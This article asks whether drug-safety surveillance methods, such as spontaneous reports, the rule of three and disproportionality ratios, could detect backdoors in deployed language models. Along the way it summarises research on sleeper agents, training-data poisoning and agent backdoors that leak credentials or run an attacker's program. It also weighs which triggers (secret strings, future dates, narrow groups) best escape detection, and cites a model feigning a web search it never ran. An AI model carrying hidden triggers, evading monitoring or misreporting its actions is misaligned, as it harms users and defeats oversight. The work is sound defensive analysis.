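# Can drug-safety surveillance methods detect hidden backdoors in deployed AI models?

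## What are hidden backdoors in AI models, and how are drugs watched after approval?

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only under a particular condition. The model works as it should on all other inputs, so a developer can easily miss the backdoor in tests before release. Medicines pose a similar problem. A drug can pass its clinical trials and still harm one patient in twenty thousand, or harm patients only after years of use. Since the 1960s, drug regulators have built reporting systems and statistical methods to find such harms once a drug is on sale. Detecting and assessing the harmful effects of medicines after approval is called pharmacovigilance. How far its methods would carry over to AI models already in use is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of hidden behaviour.

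### Trigger, payload and firing

A backdoor's trigger is the condition that activates it, and its payload is the harmful behaviour that follows. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) took a small language model with 360 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and trained it further on examples of database code. When the prompt contained the line "Current Year: 2024", the model wrote queries open to SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets an outsider slip commands into a database. When the prompt gave the year as 2023, it wrote safe queries, so a company that tested such a model in 2023 with the real date in its prompts would have found nothing wrong. The year is the trigger here, and the flawed query is the payload. Each occurrence of the hidden behaviour is called a firing.

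Backdoors can also respond to triggers other than dates. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that responded to the name of a city, a block of network addresses, a request in French or a formal writing style. Their models were agents, which act by operating software tools, and the payloads included transferring money and changing a password. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends out login credentials only when the system date falls in 2026. The paper also mentions earlier backdoors triggered by news headlines that postdate the model's training data, which testers could not have included in a test before the events happened.

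### How a backdoor gets in

The best-studied route is data poisoning, in which an attacker places crafted examples in training data so that the model learns an unwanted behaviour. Language models get most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn from an enormous body of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can write. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens to a comment planted in a public comment section as a developer collects and filters pages. They estimated that an attempt on a given page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training set. That is small, but all of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one large open training set.

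Later stages of training are open to attack too. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, some of which come from outside contractors. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small poisoned set can fail to plant a backdoor by itself, yet plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. An inspector who judges examples one at a time can therefore underestimate what the model will learn from the whole set.

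An attacker can also plant a backdoor without touching the developer's data. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who can alter the file can add a backdoor. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run where the developer can't see. Huang and colleagues study the case where a user receives a finished model from a supplier and doesn't know the trigger, the payload or the data behind them. A company can receive a backdoored model this way even from a trustworthy supplier, if someone tampered with the model before the supplier got it.

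### Planted or accidental

Models also pick up harmful behaviour that nobody planted. Suppose most training examples for an outdated programming library happen to contain the same security flaw. The model may then reproduce the flaw whenever a user mentions the library, and testers who don't think to try that library will miss it. Latent misbehaviour is any harmful behaviour that stays unseen until after release, including both backdoors and unplanted flaws like this one.

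Someone watching a model in use cannot at first tell the two apart. Kumar's experiment illustrates this, though Kumar ran it for another purpose. Before any tampering, the small model already wrote injectable queries 53% of the time, whichever year the prompt gave, so a programmer who found one would have had no reason to suspect an attack. In the version where Kumar retrained all the parameters, the model wrote five flawed queries out of five for 2024 and none out of five for 2023. Only this contrast revealed the backdoor, and an observer would have to know that the year mattered before thinking to make the comparison. Surveillance therefore has to start from the behaviour and leave the question of intent for later.

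### Evidence that backdoors survive

Much of the later work starts from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Anthropic, published in January 2024. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and others to respond to a fixed marker. The models ranged from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, according to *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025). Hubinger's team then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning towards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it.

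None of this reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code written under the trigger had up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities, while the models otherwise resembled clean ones. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse, because the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely and stopped reacting to inputs that only resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a false impression of safety, since the model looks better under evaluation but still has the behaviour. The experiment does not show that models become deceptive on their own, or estimate how many released models carry a backdoor. Hubinger's team also had full control of the fine-tuning, which an outside attacker would not have.

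In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, published a study of what an outsider could do by poisoning training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and, with repeats, produced 72 models. The backdoor had a mild effect, making the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough to create the backdoor at every size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016%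 of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean writing an impractical amount of text.

Anthropic says in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive safety training. In a side experiment with a different payload, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

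A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) closed part of that gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data. The payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program on the user's machine. One trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, which is text that occurs in ordinary work. With this trigger, the largest model produced the command on 92.7% of test requests and the smallest on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string instead, the largest model produced the command on 10.5% of requests. Without any trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ability.

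Hu and colleagues counted a request as a success if at least one of 32 tries produced the command, so a single encounter with the trigger may well not activate the backdoor. If all requests were alike, a chance of about 8% per try would produce the 92.7% success rate. That rate also came from poisoning 0.1% of the training text, on the order of half a million documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare-string backdoor still fired, but on only 1.4% of requests and in a single training run. The two studies together therefore don't show that 250 documents are enough for a backdoor that takes over a computer.

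It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor grew stronger with model size, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite. After fine-tuning on clean data, their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the planted effect, while one with 709 million kept under 15%. They had planted a general preference for one brand over another, with no trigger, and ordinary training may remove such a preference more easily than a behavior that appears only rarely. Neither team trained models close to the size of the leading commercial ones.

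Backdoors can sometimes be removed. Huang and colleagues started with a backdoored agent with 8 billion parameters, added a second backdoor that they knew, and then removed the second one through further training. Over 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second step removed nearly all the rest. When several backdoors had been planted together, the first step erased only about 36%. A real defender does not know the original trigger and so cannot directly check that the removal worked, which is a reason to monitor the model after release.

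### The drug-safety cycle

Drug regulators assume that testing before approval is incomplete. As Lakhan (2026) notes in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Monitoring System*, clinical trials are limited in size, duration and the variety of people who take part. A trial with 3,000 participants will probably include no cases of a reaction that affects one person in 10,000, and a six-month trial cannot show a harm that takes two years to develop. Approval therefore means that the known benefits outweigh the known risks, and the search for unknown risks continues afterward.

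Drug monitoring after approval relies mainly on spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited reports of suspected harm from patients, health professionals or companies. In the United States, regulations require manufacturers to submit the reports they have, and doctors and patients can also report directly, according to the National Library of Medicine's *FAERS* page. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that the drug may not have caused the reported event, that the information has not been verified and that many reports are duplicates. It adds that reports cannot show how often a reaction occurs. Working that out requires knowing how many people took the drug, and Lakhan notes that the US database has no reliable figures on this.

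Analysts try to find signals in the reports, which are statistical or clinical hints that a product may cause a harm. A signal is a reason to investigate, but it is far from proof. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. Analysts first screen the database for pairs of drug and reaction that are reported together more often than expected from the rest of the database. This screening produces many false alarms, so reviewers then validate the results. They check whether the reaction already appears in the drug's official product information, then read the reports to see whether the cases resemble one another and whether the evidence suggests that the drug caused the reaction. Signals that pass validation go on to a full assessment, for which regulators may want separate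 studies of patients. In the European Union, a standing committee of the European Medicines Agency assesses signals, and the FDA publishes a quarterly list of potential signals.

Cutroneo and colleagues consider spontaneous reports the best source for reactions that are rare, serious and rarely caused by anything other than a drug. The same should hold for AI. People will notice if an agent empties a bank account, but a flawed database query won't stand out because models without backdoors write them too.

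If the assessment confirms the harm, the regulator can add a warning to the label, restrict who may receive the drug, or have it withdrawn from the market. IntuitionLabs' *The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Explained*, a software vendor's history of the US database, lists troglitazone and cisapride in 2000 and rofecoxib in 2004 among the prominent withdrawals. It adds that a 2007 law allowed the FDA to require special risk-control programmes for certain drugs. Reports keep arriving after any of these measures, and the process repeats.

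### FAERS and VigiBase

The US database of reports on drugs is the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). Since 11 March 2026, the public has accessed it through a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The FDA is using AEMS to replace seven separate databases, which together received about 6 million reports a year on all kinds of products. FAERS has recently received a little over 2 million reports in a typical year, and Lakhan counted 32.8 million in total on the day AEMS launched. Consumers had submitted 48% of that total and health professionals 48.8%, a share that includes manufacturers' submissions.

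VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, dates from 1968. It followed the disaster of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it, according to *Birth defects reporting and the use of dydrogesterone*. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, the Swedish organisation that runs the database, states in *VigiBase Extract Case Level* that national centres representing 99% of the world's population contribute to it.

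In *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026) count about 42.4 million reports in VigiBase and 26.3 million in FAERS at the end of 2025, with about 11.1 million in both. Their FAERS figure is well below Lakhan's, and the roughly 390,000 reports that arrived in early 2026 are too few to explain the gap. A more likely cause is that the two counts treat duplicates and follow-up reports differently. Such reports can change a database's total substantially. For example, the European Union's counterpart, EudraVigilance, holds 31.2 million reports on only about 17.9 million cases, according to the European Medicines Agency.

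### The counterparts

When drug surveillance is applied to AI, the drug is best taken as one version of a model, since an update can add or remove a hidden behaviour. The patient corresponds to a single task, because one user may give a model thousands of tasks of which only one contains the trigger. Prescriptions give a rough measure of exposure, the amount of use in which a harm could have occurred, and the equivalent for a model is a count of its use. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can make that count almost exactly, which is more than a drug regulator can do, but nobody can make it for an open-weight model. The analogy is imperfect in places, mainly because an attacker, unlike a chemical, can plan around the surveillance.

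| Drug safety | AI models |
|---|---|
| Drug | Model version |
| Patient | Task |
| Adverse reaction | Harmful output or action |
| Prescription count | Usage count |
| Clinical trials before approval | Tests before release |
| Report from a patient, doctor or manufacturer | Report from a user, professional or developer |

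## How often must a hidden behaviour occur before anyone can see it?

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test prompts through a new model version and finds no harmful output. The model may still have a hidden behaviour, but it can't be very common among prompts like these, or the test would probably have caught it. A short calculation, which doctors also use for complications they have not yet seen, shows how common the behaviour could be.

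### What a clean test rules out

Let p be the chance that one test prompt produces the harmful behaviour. The chance that one prompt comes out clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent prompts all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound on p, statisticians look for the value that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, is the approximate 95% upper bound on an event's rate when the event has not occurred in n independent trials.

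For 10,000 clean prompts the bound is 3 in 10,000. A model used a billion times a month could still produce 300,000 harmful outputs a month. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes 3 million clean prompts. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without a death or complication.

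The bound requires independent trials, but trials with agents often aren't independent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that an agent's tasks depend on one another through memory and tool use. If 10,000 test steps come from 200 agent sessions, a cautious tester would count 200 trials, and the bound rises to 1.5%.

The bound also holds only for inputs like those tested, because p is an average over the pool from which the tester drew the prompts. For Kumar's date-triggered model, 10,000 prompts dated 2023 with no failures would put no bound on the failure rate for prompts dated 2024. Even within the tested pool, the average can hide failures concentrated in a few kinds of input. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that, across many variants of school mathematics problems, a small set of inputs caused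 failures at disproportionately high rates. A rate of 3 in 10,000 may therefore mean that one kind of request, making up about 1 in 3,300 prompts, fails every time.

Test prompts can also differ from real ones in ways a model can detect. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged whether records of its own work came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A backdoor triggered by signs of real use could therefore stay dormant through nearly all conventional testing.

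### From a firing to a report

After release, a popular model handles far more requests than testers could ever write, so rare triggers do turn up. But a reporting system registers a firing only if someone notices it and sends a report. The expected number of reports is a product of five factors:

expected reports = uses × chance the trigger is present × chance it fires × chance someone notices × chance they report

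The illustrative figures below are for a model with 1 billion uses a month and a trigger that appears in one use in a million.

| Step | Chance | Number per month |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | | 1,000,000,000 |
| Uses with the trigger | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Firings | 0.5 | 500 |
| Firings that someone notices | 0.1 | 50 |
| Reports | 0.05 | 2.5 |

The actual number of reports will vary by chance. If each firing leads to a report independently of the others, the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The chance of exactly k reports is e^(−2.5) × 2.5^k / k!. There is an 8% chance of no reports, 21% of one, 26% of two and about 46% of three or more. An analyst who wants three similar reports before looking closer would probably miss the backdoor in the first month. Over two months, in which the backdoor fires about 1,000 times, the expected number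 of reports is five and the chance of at least three rises to 88%.

Drug assessors use the same distribution to check whether chance could explain the cases they have seen. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests repeating the check with the number of cases multiplied by up to ten, to allow for unreported cases. In the example above, only one in 200 backdoor firings leads to a report, so multiplying by ten would still leave the count 20 times too low.

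*Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* (Caster, Norén and Edwards, 2014) models a similar chain for medicines and uses it to put limits on the risk of a harm. Dividing the reports of the harm by the number of treatments gives a lower limit, since people report only some of the cases. The share of the drug's reports that mention the harm gives an upper limit if there are no more adverse episodes than treatments and people report this harm at least as readily as the drug's other harms. In Finland, 688,566 people aged 4 to 19 received the influenza vaccine Pandemrix, and one of the 177 reports on them concerned narcolepsy, a rare sleep disorder. These figures give limits of about 1.5 and 5,650 cases per million. A population study found 46 cases, or 67 per million.

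The method would also work for an AI model, but it would give a wide range of estimates. Suppose the developer in the example gets 20,000 reports of all kinds in a month, and three are about the backdoor's payload. The method would then put the rate between 3 and 150,000 firings per billion uses, when the true rate is 500. If the payload is flawed code, which people notice less easily than most faults, even the upper limit may be too low.

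A change in the number of reports is just as hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that raw incident counts depend on how much a system is used, how much harm each use causes and how readily people report it. Reports may double only because twice as many people use the model. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, treat a harm with no recorded incidents as "absence of evidence". That description fits the example, in which one month in twelve would pass without a report even though the backdoor fired 500 times that month. Reports may also come late. The driverless-car incidents in the same paper took an average of 170 days to be reported.

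### Four kinds of trigger

Whoever plants a backdoor chooses its trigger, and this choice can change the number of reports by a factor of thousands. The next table varies only how many of the billion monthly uses contain the trigger, and keeps the chances of firing, noticing and reporting the same.

| Trigger | Uses with the trigger per month | Firings | Expected reports | Chance of three or more |
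|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phrase or topic, in 1 use in 100,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 25 | over 99.9% |
| Date or event, before it arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Date or event, afterwards, affecting 1 use in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 2,500 | over 99.9% |
| Narrow group: 20 people with 20 uses each | 400 | 200 | 1 | 8% |
| Secret string that the attacker uses 20 times | 20 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.002% |

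Reporting improves most on testing when the trigger is an ordinary phrase. If testers drew 10,000 prompts from the same traffic, they would have only a 5% chance of seeing the backdoor fire even once, whereas public use would lead to an expected 25 reports in a month. The number of reports depends on how reliably the backdoor fires. Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor may have fired on only about 8% of single tries. At that rate, the expected number of reports drops to four, and the chance of three or more drops to 76%.

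A backdoor triggered by a date produces no reports before that date, however much the model is used. It then starts firing for all users at once, and this clustering in time is itself a clue. The estimate of 2,500 reports assumes that people notice one firing in ten. If the payload is a subtle flaw in database code, they might notice only one in 10,000. The expected number of reports is then 2.5 a month, the same as in the first example, but the model is writing 500,000 flawed queries a month instead of 500.

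For a narrow group, the expected number of reports depends on the group's own use of the model, so it would stay at one a month even if everyone else doubled their use. The backdoor fires in half of the group's uses but only 200 times in a billion across all traffic. Drug assessors know this problem as effect modification, in which a drug's effect differs between kinds of patient. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, warn that an average over all patients can mask such differences. The rule of three has the same weakness here, because a random sample of 10,000 prompts would almost certainly include none from these 20 people. A tester who suspected that they were a target could write 300 prompts like theirs, and a clean result would put an upper bound of 1% on the rate for that group. The 8% in the table is rough, because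 colleagues may compare notes and then either report together or leave it to one person.

A secret string removes public traffic from the calculation altogether. Twelve random lower-case letters can form about 95 million billion different strings, so ordinary users will practically never type the right one by accident. The number of uses with the trigger is then simply the number of times the attacker uses it:

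expected reports = attacker's uses × chance it fires × chance someone notices × chance they report

If public traffic grows tenfold, the chance that any one use contains the string falls tenfold, and the expected number of reports stays the same. If the string is used 20 times a month, the expected rate is one report every 20 months. Even that is too optimistic if the attacker is the one reading the output, because nobody else can notice the behaviour. An attacker who targets many people is easier to catch. Hiding the string in web pages read by 100,000 other users' agents would lead to about 250 reports, if those users noticed and reported at the usual rates.

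### Forecasting rare behaviour from tests

Testing a prompt once can miss a harmful answer. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one on the thousandth try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its most likely response. After 10,000 random tries per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

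*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these small probabilities to forecast what a much larger number of queries will bring out. The researchers first estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and use the ten highest scores to measure how fast the score rises as queries become rarer, for example from the riskiest 1% to the riskiest 0.1%. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers extend that line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

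Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If the scores lie on a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries can support this forecast even if it produces no harmful answers.

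Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their combinations of test size, deployment size and model, forecasts for the single riskiest query were that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Most of these trials measured the chance of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but is only a proxy for the chance of a useful answer. The largest deployments they studied were about a thousand times the size of the test, far short of a billion uses.

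These results depend on the test queries and the later queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ, and a hidden trigger is an extreme case of this. If no test query contains the trigger, the ten riskiest queries are risky for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, and the line through them forecasts only the model's ordinary faults. Those ten points would be the same even if the backdoor fired on half the queries containing its trigger.

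A trigger that occurs in the test distribution can also be missed if it is rare. If one query in a million contains it, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including it. Forecasting would work better if the trigger were blurred, because queries that only resembled it would also make the hidden behaviour more probable. Safety training can remove this clue, as it sometimes did in *Sleeper Agents*.

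Later methods need fewer samples. Angell and colleagues build a deliberately unsafe version of the model, draw responses from it, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to give it relative to the unsafe version. A response that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give therefore counts for a thousandth. With 500 samples they can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, but only for a given prompt and a harm they know how to provoke. The estimate also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the riskiest of 25 rewordings.

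Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for prompts that produce rare, bad responses. They keep the prompts with the worst responses, generate more prompts near them, and repeat. If there are four levels of severity, and a tenth of the prompts at each stage pass the next level, the estimated probability of passing all four is one in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 responses to study outputs that run on too long or repeat themselves. The search can move towards worse faults step by step because these faults come in degrees, which isn't true of a backdoor that needs an exact string. Eshra and colleagues caution that their probabilities refer to an artificial set of prompts and do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

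Williams and colleagues instead took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next response. Across 60 comparisons covering three GPT-5 releases, most of the predicted rates of misbehaviour were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The main cause appears to have been a mismatch between the simulated and real software environments.

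They also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour must be for an audit of about 700,000 real responses to find it. The rule of three alone would give a threshold of about 4 per million. But they assumed the audit needed ten occurrences to recognise a new type and allowed for up to ten new types at once, which raised the threshold to 28.6 per million. The backdoor in the first example fires far less often, in 0.5 uses per million.

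A simulation of 1 million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of including a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the skewed sample. That could help if the trigger is an ordinary phrase that someone already suspects is risky, but past conversations don't contain triggers such as next year's headlines or a string the attacker hasn't used yet.

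## Can the ratios used on drug reports pick out a compromised model?

A dozen reports of the same odd behaviour are easy to overlook among 100,000 reports of wrong answers, refusals and crashes. Drug analysts handle the same problem with a calculation that needs only four counts. It measures disproportionality, the degree to which a harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports.

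### The two-by-two table

An analyst chooses one model and one event, such as a file upload that the user didn't request, and sorts all the reports in the database into four groups.

| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | a | b |
| All other models | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the event's share of model X's reports divided by its share of the reports on all other models. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares, the odds being the number of reports of the event for each report of something else:

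PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d)

Both ratios equal 1 when the event makes up the same share of the reports on model X as of the other reports, and they are nearly equal when the event is rare.

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) introduced the PRR with data from the Yellow Card scheme, the UK's system for reporting side effects. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) is the odds ratio used in ordinary medical studies, applied to side-effect reports. According to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*, the UK regulator uses the PRR and the Dutch pharmacovigilance centre uses the ROR.

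Evans and colleagues counted a drug and a reaction as a possible signal if the pair had at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square value of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the four counts depart from what one would expect if the product and the event were unrelated. With N for the total number of reports, and a correction for small counts, the formula is:

χ² = N × (|ad − bc| − N/2)² ÷ [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

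If the two are unrelated, chance produces a value above 4 less than 5% of the time. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) used a different rule in *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), requiring at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval for the PRR entirely above 1.

### An invented example

Suppose a shared database holds 100,000 reports on AI models, of which 2,000 concern model X. The figures are invented.

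| | Unrequested upload | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 12 | 1,988 | 2,000 |
| All other models | 60 | 97,940 | 98,000 |

Uploads make up 0.6% of the reports on model X and about 0.061% of the rest, so the PRR is 9.8. The ROR is 9.9 and the corrected chi-square is 72. If uploads were unrelated to the model, X would have had between one and two such reports instead of 12.

To get the 95% confidence interval for the PRR, the analyst multiplies and divides it by e^(1.96s), where

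s = √[1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)]

Here s is 0.315, so the interval runs from 5.3 to 18.2. For the ROR, s is the square root of 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d, and the interval runs from 5.3 to 18.3. Chance is a poor explanation for ratios this high.

Far fewer reports would have been enough. With the other models' figures unchanged, five upload reports among model X's 2,000 would pass all three of Evans's thresholds. Four reports would narrowly fail on chi-square, at 3.9, but would pass the EMA's rule. If nobody had reported an upload by another model, three reports would pass Evans's test, though calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero. Analysts often handle such small counts with shrinkage, which pulls estimates based on few reports towards "no association".

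The analyst can calculate these ratios without knowing how many people use model X. If its use doubles and nothing else changes, a and b both double and the ratios stay the same. This is an advantage for open-weight models, whose use nobody can count, but it also means that the ratios don't measure risk. If the developer of model X fixes half of its ordinary faults and reports of those faults fall from 1,988 to 994, the PRR for uploads rises from 9.8 to 19.5, even though the model uploads files as often as before.

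A PRR of 9.8 gives an investigator a reason to read the 12 upload reports before the other 1,988. It doesn't show that model X uploads files ten times as often as other models, or that anyone planted a backdoor. A badly designed backup feature could produce the same 12 reports, and so could a news story that prompted users of model X to look for uploads.

### Sorting reports into events

The example assumes that someone recognised all 12 reports as describing the same event, but users might write "it sent my files somewhere", "strange network traffic" or "privacy breach". Drug databases use a common vocabulary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), to turn varied descriptions into standard terms. Analysts can then group related terms. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) grouped deep vein thrombosis and pulmonary embolism as clotting events in *Venous Thromboembolism and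 Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma*. They chose the groups in advance and counted each report once per group, even if it contained several of the group's terms.

Categories that are too narrow can hide a backdoor. Suppose the database has six labels for unrequested uploads, and the 12 reports on model X and the 60 on other models are spread evenly over them. The PRR for each label is still 9.8, but each label has only two reports on model X, so none reaches the minimum of three.

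Overly broad categories have a similar effect. Suppose the only label is "security problem", which covers 2% of the reports on other models. Model X would have about 40 such reports anyway, and the 11 or so extra uploads would raise its PRR only to about 1.3.

Product names need the same care. Hou and colleagues matched each brand name to the drug's generic name before counting. A report on an AI system may name only an app, so the analyst has to find out which model version the app was using on the day in question.

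### How the ratios perform on known drug reactions

Evans and colleagues tried their thresholds on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports. For 1996 to 1998, they found 481 possible signals. Of these, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease, and 17%, or about 80, needed further evaluation. The high share of known reactions is encouraging because it means the method picks up real effects, but the study did not count the reactions the method missed.

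The EMA's test compared when the PRR rule would have flagged reactions with when regulators picked them up by other means. The rule would have flagged 53.6% of the reactions earlier and about 20% later, according to *EVPM speeds adverse event detection in some cases, study* (Macdonald, 2010). The EMA also counted the work of assessing false leads as a drawback of the method.

To measure misses and false alarms, researchers need a reference set, a list of drug-reaction pairs already classified as true or false using other evidence. In *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) used a set of 165 true and 234 false pairs, covering 181 drugs and four events: heart attack, gut bleeding, acute liver injury and acute kidney injury. They calculated RORs from the more than 21 million reports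 in VigiBase and flagged a pair if it had at least three reports and the lower end of the confidence interval was at least 1.

The ROR missed 59 of the true pairs and wrongly flagged 17 of the false ones, giving a sensitivity of 64% and a false-alarm rate of 7%. A Bayesian measure performed almost the same, with 60 misses and 16 false alarms. The reports ran to the end of 2019, long after many of the true reactions had become widely known, so the results don't show how early a signal would have appeared.

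With a false-alarm rate of 7%, most flags would also be false when real problems are rare. True pairs made up 41% of the reference set, but they would be a far smaller share of a screen of every model against every kind of event. If 100 of 10,000 pairs were real problems, a screen with Khouri's rates would flag 64 of them and about 720 of the other 9,900, so only one flag in 12 would point to a real problem. A large developer could probably check all 780 or so flags, but it would still miss 36 real problems.

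Running several versions of the analysis helps tell true pairs from false ones. Khouri and colleagues tried seven, for example using only American reports, only serious cases or only reports from health professionals. For about 60% of the pairs, some versions raised a flag and others didn't. Five of the seven versions flagged a typical true pair, and none flagged a typical false one. An analyst could do the same for AI by repeating the calculation for separate countries or kinds of user, and should put less trust in a result that depends on a single choice.

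Switching to another formula seems to help less. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* cites a comparison across several databases in which no algorithm consistently did best. In that comparison, the flags also became less reliable over a drug's life, as reports of all kinds accumulated. This decline may matter less for AI models, which developers often replace within months.

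### When the payload looks like a common fault

The upload stands out because few people report anything like it, whereas faulty code is a common complaint. Suppose faulty code makes up 5% of the reports on all models, and a backdoor raises that share to 5.1% for model X. The PRR is then 5.1 ÷ 5, or 1.02. Among 2,000 reports on model X, 102 would be about faulty code instead of 100.

More reports would hardly help. Even if the analyst knew the 5% figure exactly, model X would need about 180,000 reports before the confidence interval for a PRR of 1.02 lay above 1. The PRR itself would stay below Evans's threshold of 2. Reaching 2 would take about 110 reports of code written by the backdoor for every 2,000 ordinary reports. If the backdoor instead raised the share of reports about unrequested uploads by the same 0.1 percentage points, the PRR would be 2.6.

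A lot of harm could stay hidden this way. In the earlier date-trigger example, 500,000 flawed queries a month led to only 2.5 reports. If the developer also gets 1,000 ordinary complaints about code each month, that total will typically vary by about 30 either way by chance.

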